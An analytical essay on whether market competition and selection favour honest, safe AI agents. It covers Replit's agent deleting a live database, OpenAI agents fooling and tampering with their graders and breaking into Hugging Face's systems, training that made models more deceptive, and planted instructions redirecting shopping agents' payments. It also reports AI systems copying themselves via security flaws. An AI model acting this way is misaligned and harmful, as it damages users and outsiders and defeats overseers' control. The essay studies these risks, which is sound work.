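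Distrust is one possible reason for the weekly pattern, but the pattern can't show it. An agent that finishes a day's work in an hour doesn't need to run on Sunday, and new customers who use AI only at the office would lower Sunday's share even if existing customers changed nothing. Weekday tasks can also run unsupervised, since experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without asking them first. The figures rule out large numbers of agents working through the weekend, but not a lot of unsupervised work between Monday and Friday.

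### What happens after a failure

Replit kept growing after a widely reported failure in July 2025, when its agent deleted a live database. In September the company announced that its annualised revenue had grown from $2.8 million to about $150 million in less than a year. Buyers may still have punished the failure, since revenue might have grown even faster without it. Replit also responded by separating customers' test databases from their live ones, as people who trust the market to correct such failures would expect.

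Anthropic's customers put up with more ordinary failures. Ramp reported frequent outages, usage limits and complaints about Claude's answers in the spring of 2026, just as Anthropic passed OpenAI. Kharazian thought at the time that customers could easily switch to Codex, which would mean they stayed because they still preferred Claude. But Wang and colleagues had found that switching costs were rising, so some customers may have stayed because leaving was a chore.

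The autumn of 2026 offers another test, because both companies published accounts of their agents' misconduct by mid-October.

| Change from the month before | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses paying, October | up 1.1 points | flat |
| Spending, October | up 0.5% | up 2.1% |
| Spending, November | up 5.5% | down 6.2% |

Buyers do not appear to have punished both companies for their damaging news in October, since spending on their products moved in opposite directions in November. Kharazian attributes falls in AI spending mainly to price cuts, so OpenAI's drop may not mean that customers left.

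Buyers could easily have punished Anthropic modestly without it showing in these figures. If news of the incidents had made 2% of Anthropic's business customers leave in October, its share of businesses would have fallen by about 0.9 points, which is smaller than the ordinary monthly changes in 2026 of about one to six points. Growth in the whole market would also have offset the loss. A proper test would compare buyers who had heard of an incident with similar buyers who hadn't, and follow both for several months.

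Most of the harm in these incidents also fell on outsiders, so buyers had little reason to leave unless they feared the same would happen to them.

Buyers have responded much more clearly to large bills. Forrester reports that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of what it cost to run, and Ramp notes that Uber had spent its 2026 AI budget by the spring. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a business revolt over costs as a threat to Anthropic's greatest strength. An excessive bill passes all three tests for what the market corrects, because it hurts the buyer, arrives within a month and has the seller's name on it.

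### The Pentagon's objection

The US government, a very large customer, punished Anthropic for keeping limits on the use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that in February President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it included safeguards on surveillance and the use of force, so the two companies disagreed partly about what a contract had to guarantee.

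Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly protect people who are not the customer. For the Pentagon, they only removed uses it wanted to keep open, which makes the case a clear example of how weakly the market protects third parties from harm. The case is also unusual because the government could order every agency to stop using the supplier and label it a danger to others, whereas most companies that dislike a supplier's terms can only buy elsewhere. In August, a federal district court ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider.

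The public reaction, by contrast, favoured Anthropic. The singer Katy Perry and Senator Brian Schatz both said they had started using Claude, and Ramp suggested that the backlash against OpenAI's agreement might help explain Anthropic's popularity. The backlash is a poor explanation for February's jump, because Trump gave his order on the 27th. March is a better test. Anthropic gained 6.2 points, its largest gain in the table, but OpenAI also gained 0.8 points. Some businesses may have rewarded Anthropic's stand, or simply heard more about the company, but few seem to have dropped OpenAI immediately, though its share fell by 2.9 points in April.

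According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in the filing that the dispute could badly damage its reputation whoever wins in court, and that customers may delay purchases, demand extra protection in their contracts or not buy at all. Its share of business customers nevertheless more than doubled between January and October. If the dispute discouraged commercial buyers, other attractions easily outweighed it.

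### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are an older market for autonomous agents, and they too can hurt people who never bought a ride. Several companies have competed in this market long enough to show what happens after a serious failure.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour when two systems tried to control the car. The employee behind the wheel was looking at a phone. Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test, and the company stopped testing on public roads for about nine months. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Riders had little part in these outcomes,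 since most of them were still buying trips from human drivers.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco when it had its worst accident. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise took its fleet off the road, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

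Cruise's collapse shows that an untrustworthy agent can ruin its maker, but a regulator acted first. Once Cruise had no permit to carry riders, they could not choose to leave it. General Motors also cited the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market as a reason for leaving, so Cruise might have struggled even without the accident.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, kept its permits and grew. Its paid rides rose from about 100,000 a week in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in early 2026. Its own researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 with human driving on similar roads and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The company with a strong safety record gained ground after its rival's failure, much as people who expect a race to the top would predict. But safety was not Waymo's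 only advantage, since it also had Alphabet's money and many years of development.

Tesla started carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat to monitor the car, and began removing these monitors from some cars in January 2026. In California, where it had no permit for a driverless service, it kept a human driver at the wheel. Tesla used the same technology in both places but was more cautious where the law required it, which suggests that riders' demand for safety did not determine how careful it was.

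A good safety record is also hard to prove for software agents. American roads see roughly one death for every 100 million miles of driving, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless fleet is at least that safe. A buyer worried that an office agent might cause a very rare disaster would need a similarly long record, but has far fewer tasks to learn from. Waymo could gather evidence sooner by counting less serious crashes, which happen more often. Developers of agents could likewise count near misses if they agreed on what to count.

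Other features of the car market do not carry over to office agents. A crash leaves a damaged car and often an injured person, and witnesses call the police. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The company that runs a robotaxi usually controls its software and chooses where it operates, so an injured person knows whom to blame. When an office agent causes harm, it is often unclear who is responsible. Robotaxis spread one city at a time, which limits how far a dangerous flaw spreads before somebody finds it, whereas a new version of an agent can reach millions of customers in a day.

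People who aren't customers of a self-driving car company can collect their own evidence of how its cars behave. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The school district complained, federal regulators investigated, and Waymo recalled its software to correct the fault. The owner of a small website can rarely produce comparable evidence against the disguised agents that keep visiting it, and no regulator has the power to take those agents out of service.

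## Whether honest or deceptive agents win when agents compete with each other

When a household's shopping agent asks a restaurant's ordering agent for a price, people may never read the conversation. The developers can still see which versions of their agents close the most deals, keep those, and drop the rest. If lying helps close deals, this process could produce agents that lie even though nobody asked for them, but it could produce honest agents if agents refuse to deal with liars.

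### How selection could favour deception

Evolution by natural selection does not require DNA. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three sufficient conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents plausibly meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones and imitate whatever sells.

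An agent can spread by being useful or just by appearing useful. Hendrycks imagines one company that tells its agent never to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and break the law as well, so it will tend to win wherever lawbreaking goes unpunished. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the agent wanting to survive.

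*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) also counts selection pressures among seven factors that make groups of AI systems risky. Hendrycks goes much further and expects the most influential AI systems to become selfish and people to lose control of them. The three conditions alone don't imply this outcome. Guide dogs also vary, resemble their parents and reproduce at different rates, but they have become gentler because people chose which ones to breed.

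### What a breeder can see

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development resembles domestication more than life in the wild, because developers look ahead and select the traits they want, which could include obedience. As Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) puts it, "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

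In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their April 2026 warning about evolvable AI, meaning systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which systems spread without human control. They don't consider the ecosystem scenario mere speculation, because some AI systems have already exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. But developers still decide which commercial agents to release, so the market for agents mostly fits the breeder scenario.

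Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, adds that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving anyone. A moth's misleading wing pattern spreads because it helps the moth survive, whereas a model's future copies don't depend on whether its lies succeed. This is true of a model that nobody retrains, but if a developer trains the next version on conversations that ended in a sale, lies that led to sales can spread. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count market performance and engagement among the selection pressures on AI, and want developers to record each agent's lineage, including its prompts, memories and tools.

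A breeder can select against deception only by detecting it. Suppose a developer copies each version of a sales agent in proportion to its sales. Deceptive versions sell *g* times as much as honest ones, and in each round the developer catches and deletes a share *d* of them. The ratio of deceptive to honest versions then changes by a factor of *g*(1 − *d*) per round, so deceptive versions die out if

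*d* > 1 − 1/*g*.

To stop deceptive versions from spreading, the developer needs to catch only 5.7% of them in each round if deception raises sales by 6%, but more than half if it doubles sales. With a 6% advantage and no checks, deceptive versions grow from 1% of the total to half in about 79 rounds.

But some lies are easier to catch than others. Suppose deception again raises sales by 6%, and the developer catches and removes 20% of crude liars per round but only 2% of subtle ones. Crude liars then decline by about 15% a round relative to honest versions, while subtle ones gain about 4%, so subtle deception spreads despite the checks.

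Müller and colleagues make a similar objection to relying on breeding. People judge a complex AI system by its behaviour, as a farmer judges a bull, so they can miss rare failures. A buyer can miss them for the same reason during a trial period.

Heavier punishment may not help either. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI systems that can behave well, misbehave, fake good behaviour or evade control. In their model, penalties produce real compliance only if they are strong enough to deter misconduct but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes the better option. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents devoted much of their effort to trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, which host AI models.

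### When selection favours good conduct

Selection can also favour restraint. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models agents that must choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. If every copy of an agent puts the task first, the lineage dies out the first time its environment rewards following the rule instead. A lineage can survive if some of its copies put the task first and others put the rule first.

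Suppose a copy leaves two copies if it takes the rewarded action and none otherwise. Nine rounds in ten reward doing the task, and one rewards observing the rule. If a share *f* of copies observe the rule in each round and the rest do the task, the lineage multiplies by (2(1 − *f*))⁹ × 2*f* over ten rounds.

| Share of copies that observe the rule | Growth over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| 0% | Extinct |
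| 1% | 9 times |
| 10% | 40 times |
| 50% | No growth |

The fastest-growing lineage follows the rule in 10% of cases, exactly as often as the environment rewards doing so. Selection therefore favours some good conduct here, but a developer that wanted agents to always follow the rule would have to reward them each time they did.

Lo and Zhao apply this reasoning to agents that share a model and can therefore all fail at once. If people restore the agents that served them well, helping people insures an agent against a shared failure. This advantage disappears if people's accuracy in judging which agents deserve restoring falls below a minimum, or if agents can restore themselves well enough. People may not make the effort to judge accurately, because everyone benefits from better agents but only the judges put in the effort.

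### When agents choose whom to deal with

Agents, like developers, can select other agents. An agent looking for a supplier can refuse to deal with one that cheated it, which biologists call partner choice. Companies that sell to people can lose customers in a similar way if they get a bad reputation, but an agent can remember every deal and check a stranger's record instantly.

A small repeated game shows when partner choice is enough for honest agents to win. Two agents that deal honestly earn 3 each. A cheat earns 5 and leaves its partner with a loss. After each deal, an agent has a 90% chance of wanting another, so it makes ten deals on average. An agent that is always honest therefore earns an average of 3 × 10 = 30.

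Suppose that after each fraud, other agents identify the cheat with probability *r* and never deal with it again. An agent that always cheats then earns

5/(1 − 0.9(1 − *r*)).

| Chance of identification after each fraud | What a cheat earns | What an honest agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 30 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 30 |
| 10% | 26.3 | 30 |
| 5% | 34.5 | 30 |
| 0% | 50 | 30 |

Honest agents earn more than cheats if the chance of identification is above about 7.4%, so other agents can miss most frauds and still make cheating unprofitable. This holds only if a cheat can't return under a new name. If new names are free and other agents welcome strangers, identification has no effect and the cheat earns 50, as in the last row.

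Agents can protect themselves by making newcomers earn their trust, for example by offering them only small deals at first. Suppose this costs an agent an amount *F* each time it starts trading under a new name. A cheat gains 2 more than an honest agent on a deal, but must pay *F* again under a new name if it wants another deal, which happens 90% of the time. Cheating is unprofitable if 0.9*F* is more than 2, so *F* must be more than about 2.2. An honest newcomer pays this only once, but it is still about 7% of its expected earnings of 30. Reliable proof of who owns an agent could spare honest newcomers this cost.

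A good record does not make an agent safe for every deal. At any point in this game, an honest agent's future deals are worth 27. If it could make more than 30 by cheating on one unusually large deal, it would gain overall even if everyone refused to deal with it afterwards. An agent's record can justify trusting it with ordinary purchases, but not with a house sale.

Partner choice also protects only those who can refuse to deal. Hendrycks accepts that even selfish agents may cooperate if they expect favours in return, but thinks people will have little to offer once AI systems far surpass them. Such systems might then be honest with one another but not with us. In a more immediate version of this problem, two sellers' agents that reliably keep their promises to each other are well placed to fix prices at their customers' expense.

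### Training for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model on the messages that win over an audience. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, were told to stay truthful and wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personalities who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments.

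The table gives results for that variant. The gain is the trained model's share of head-to-head choices against its untrained version, minus 50%. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages contained misrepresentation in the sales task or disinformation in the other tasks.

| Task and model | Gain, in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
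| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention it. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the news article said at least 78. The gains in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

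Training for sales can therefore make a model less honest, but these figures don't show that dishonesty produced the sales. After training, only about three more of every 1,000 Llama pitches were deceptive. Even if each of those won a sale that would otherwise have been lost, they would explain only 0.3 points of its 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from better writing or from exaggeration that the judge did not flag. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

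The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18% on average across both models and training methods, but disinformation in elections did not rise on average.

The experiment left out the conditions under which honesty is an advantage. Readers could not inspect the product, look up a claim or refuse to deal with a seller that had lied to them before. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may punish invented facts, but they also point out that buyers' agents may soon read sellers' pitches, which would make an audience of language models fairly realistic.

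### Markets in which agents buy from agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulated a market in which each customer had an agent that could search for businesses, question their agents, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer benefited only if an order included everything requested, and benefited more if the price was lower.

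When the researchers gave customer agents the three best matches for each request, the best agents came close to the ideal result. But every model strongly favoured the first offer it received. Customer agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third at most 13% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first and conclude that a business could gain more from a faster reply than from a better offer. This undermines partner choice, because an honest seller gains nothing from a good record if the buyer's agent has already paid someone else.

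Showing customers' agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they were shown.

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. These businesses invented awards and reviews, spread scares about food poisoning at rival restaurants, or planted instructions telling customers' agents to choose them.

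Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this manipulation. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate, and planted instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. Whether lying is profitable therefore depends on which agents buyers use. If only some households have an agent that resists manipulation, dishonest sellers can still profit from the others.

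Newer models may compare offers more carefully, and the best of them have become much better at resisting planted instructions. The agents also did not learn from earlier deals, so a business that cheated one customer faced the next with a clean record. The experiment therefore tested how well agents judge strangers, but not whether reputation would deter cheating.

### When rival biases cancel out

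Competition might help a user even if every agent available is biased. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that several misaligned AI systems can serve a user almost as well as a perfectly aligned one. The condition is that some weighted mix of the systems' interests comes close to the user's own:

*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*.

Here *u* is an outcome's value to the user, *U*₁ to *U*ₖ are its values to each system or its maker, the weights *w* are nonnegative, and *c* is a constant. Geometrically, the user's interests lie close to the convex hull of the systems' interests.

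Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, each with one drug. Each company values the patient's benefit as the doctor does, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the two companies' interests is the patient's benefit plus 0.15 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the biases cancel and the condition holds exactly.

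In the simplest version of the theorem, the doctor evaluates all the systems and then uses only the best one. Suppose the best available system is worth 0.6 to her, and a perfectly aligned one would be worth 0.9. Her payoff is the average of the companies' payoffs minus a constant, so if hers rises by 0.3, at least one company's payoff must rise too. That company could increase its payoff by offering the aligned system, because the doctor would choose it. An arrangement that leaves her with 0.6 is therefore not an equilibrium.

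Collina and colleagues also prove two results for a user who talks to every system before deciding. If a perfectly aligned system could lead her to her best action, she does as well in every equilibrium among misaligned systems as she would with the aligned one. A less strategic user, who reports her honest estimates and usually picks the option that looks best, does nearly as well if an aligned system could teach her roughly what each option is worth.

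The condition fails if all the systems share a bias. Suppose some patients need exercise instead of a drug. Both drug companies would lose from advice to exercise, and no weighting of their two systems removes the shared preference for drugs. Adding a third system, sponsored by an insurer that values the patient's benefit minus 0.3 for any drug prescribed, would make the average of the three match the doctor's interests exactly. The user needs systems with opposing biases, because adding a third drug company's system would not help.

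Collina and colleagues tested how easily a mix can match a person. They reworded one prompt 100 times to create slightly different AI judges, which rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mix of judges came much closer to the ratings produced with the original prompt than any single judge did. On opinion surveys, mixes of real models' answers also came closer to people's answers than any single model's did.

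Reworded prompts tend to produce errors in different directions, but commercial agents may all err in the same direction, since most of them share a few underlying models and every developer gains if its customers spend more. If all of them flatter the user, no combination of them will remove the flattery. The version in which the user picks the best system also assumes that she can measure how well each one serves her, which is difficult if an agent behaves better during the evaluation than afterwards.

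The theorem also protects only the user, and not outsiders such as the owner of a website whose defences an agent slips past.

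## Whether developers keep safety promises when rivals press them

People who never bought an agent depend partly on safety measures that developers promise to take whether or not customers ask for them. Since 2023, most leading developers have published promises about the tests they will run and the safeguards they will add before releasing more dangerous models. The theoretical models of races between developers predict that a developer will weaken such promises when keeping them would let a rival get ahead.

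### A race between paid volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this kind of pressure in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited members of the public online and asked them to play, in pairs, as companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

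A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows the average number of points a player earns if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against a safe rival |
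|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At the two higher risks, a player facing a rival who is always safe can expect to do worse by always playing unsafe, but better by doing so occasionally. In a nine-round race, a single unsafe choice puts the player half a step ahead, which wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this choice brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so it is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. Players therefore had a reason to cheat slightly, and their rivals had a reason to respond.

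The results supported neither of the hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the 241 participants in those two groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time at both levels. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played, but it did not. After seeing how the first participants behaved, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

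The clearest pattern, from an exploratory analysis, was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Fernández Domingos and Han also conclude that being behind sustains unsafe play, but the evidence for this is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, the one who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe, though this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. By contrast, among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those in the lead were estimated to be more likely to repeat it. Because earlier unsafe choices help create a lead, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

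The researchers then simulated a population in which people imitate strategies that earn more. At a maximum risk of 10%, the best strategy is to be unsafe throughout. At 60%, the best strategy starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move, while at 90% it starts safe and then does the same. But the simulation fitted the real players best when earnings had little influence on which strategies spread, so people's choices were much less orderly than this theory suggests.

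The experiment is limited evidence about how companies behave. Every participant had a rival, so it cannot show how people would have behaved without one. Players risked only a few pounds and had no customers, employees or regulators to answer to. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas a badly built agent often hurts people other than its developer. Players also saw each other's choices after every round, while a developer can hide how carefully it tests. Fudenberg and Koh found that races are harder to stop when firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped.

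The finding most likely to apply to real developers is that people match what a rival has just done. A manager who is unmoved by an abstract estimate of danger may still respond to a competitor's launch. The same habit could also help raise safety standards, since players were more careful after a rival had been careful.

### How safety frameworks spread

In a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and states which safeguards it will add if a model acquires those abilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By March 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund.

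Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging the others, and says that some companies have also built filters against biological weapons similar to its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how he thinks this imitation works. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce, but outsiders cannot check what the candidates said or what effect it had.

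The timing suggests that outside pressure mattered at least as much. The nonprofit now called METR developed the idea of such policies and published it in the same month that Anthropic published its own policy. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the next summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by a third summit in February 2025. Meta, Amazon and xAI published theirs around that deadline.

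OpenAI's quick response is therefore better evidence of imitation than the later ones, although it too came soon after a summit. A developer that publishes a framework to meet a deadline may also care less about following it. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and said it would release a revised version within three months, but did not do so until August. California, New York and the European Union have since made frameworks compulsory for some developers, so new ones are weak evidence of voluntary imitation.

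### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks include a clause that lets a developer relax its safeguards if others don't have them. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic broadened its version. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a malicious developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version covered any developer about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the danger had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

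The argument for these clauses is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another is reckless. But small increases in risk can add up when each developer relaxes because the others have. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 5%. If each developer's chance rises to 3%, the total rises to about 14%, though each can truthfully say that it has added only about two percentage points.

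Such clauses resemble the copying strategies in the experiment. Two players who copy each other stay safe if both start safe, but if one makes a single unsafe move, they then take turns repeating it. A safe move that the other player mistakes for an unsafe one has the same effect. Developers could easily make that mistake because they cannot inspect each other's safeguards.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

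On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the strongest promise in its framework, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment implied that it would pause if necessary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

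Anthropic had other reasons besides competition for changing its policy. It had found its own thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards. According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

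The revised policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while the lead lasts |
| Every close rival has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them | Yes, until it does |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

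The promises to delay cover only models advanced enough to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. They also don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is where models of AI races predict the strongest pressure to cut corners. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the new policy as a broken promise, and that some of them now regard every developer's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act. They expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but releases the model anyway. They also worry that companies that modelled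 their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken their own without offering anything in return. Most of the new policy relies on Anthropic to set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to leave out of its public reports.

Defenders reply that the old promise was less firm than it looked, because the clause about rivals already offered a way out. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a pledge it would abandon under pressure. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models, including any especially risky ones it uses only internally. It also began to publish safety goals with target dates. For these reasons Williams and Freund, who disliked the revision at first, came to see it more favourably. They think its value will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

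Anthropic has met some of the new commitments. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method for bypassing its biological and chemical weapons filters that would match the combined efforts of everyone in its public bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it did so in October, almost three months early. Meeting this goal did not require Anthropic to hold back a model, so it is only weak evidence of how the company would treat a promise that did.

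The policy has also kept changing. Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions between February and July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. These frequent revisions may mean the company is learning, but they make it harder for outsiders to know which promises will still be in force when keeping them would hurt its business.

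Anthropic has kept some promises under pressure. In the week of the February revision, it held to its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons despite the Pentagon's objections.

### Testing time and safety ratings

A developer can also weaken a promise to test its models by allowing less time for testing, even if the wording of the promise stays the same. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

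That is a fair answer for tests a computer can run, but not for laboratory trials, which need people and weeks of work. Outside testers were also short of time in 2026. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, which may have been enough to run a prepared set of tests but left little time to investigate a surprising result.

More time for testing does not help if managers ignore what the testers find. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September report in The New York Times that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that same month. The worst incident was public by then, so embarrassment, rather than staff warnings, may have prompted the delay.

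The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade developers for its AI Safety Index. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for slower AI development, and it also funded Han's work on the race experiment. Between December 2024 and December 2025, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+ and Google DeepMind's from D+ to C. In the later edition, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or lower. No company scored above D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI.

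The three leaders' grades rose during a year of intense competition, which counts against the view that racing erodes every kind of safety. Companies that face the same competitors also got very different grades, so competition alone does not determine how careful a developer is. But the experts rely heavily on public documents and on what companies tell them, so a developer can raise its grade by publishing a better policy, even if it would not follow that policy under pressure. The institute also changed its criteria between editions, and it issued these grades before Anthropic's revision.

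### Calls for a common slowdown

During 2026, people inside AI companies called more and more openly for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a joint pause, though Amodei doubted anyone could enforce it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down.

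Amodei's two reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. He feared that within a year a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet. Under his plan, developers would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' support, and those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators and had begun working with them by November. Their presence makes promises easier to verify but does not by itself slow development.
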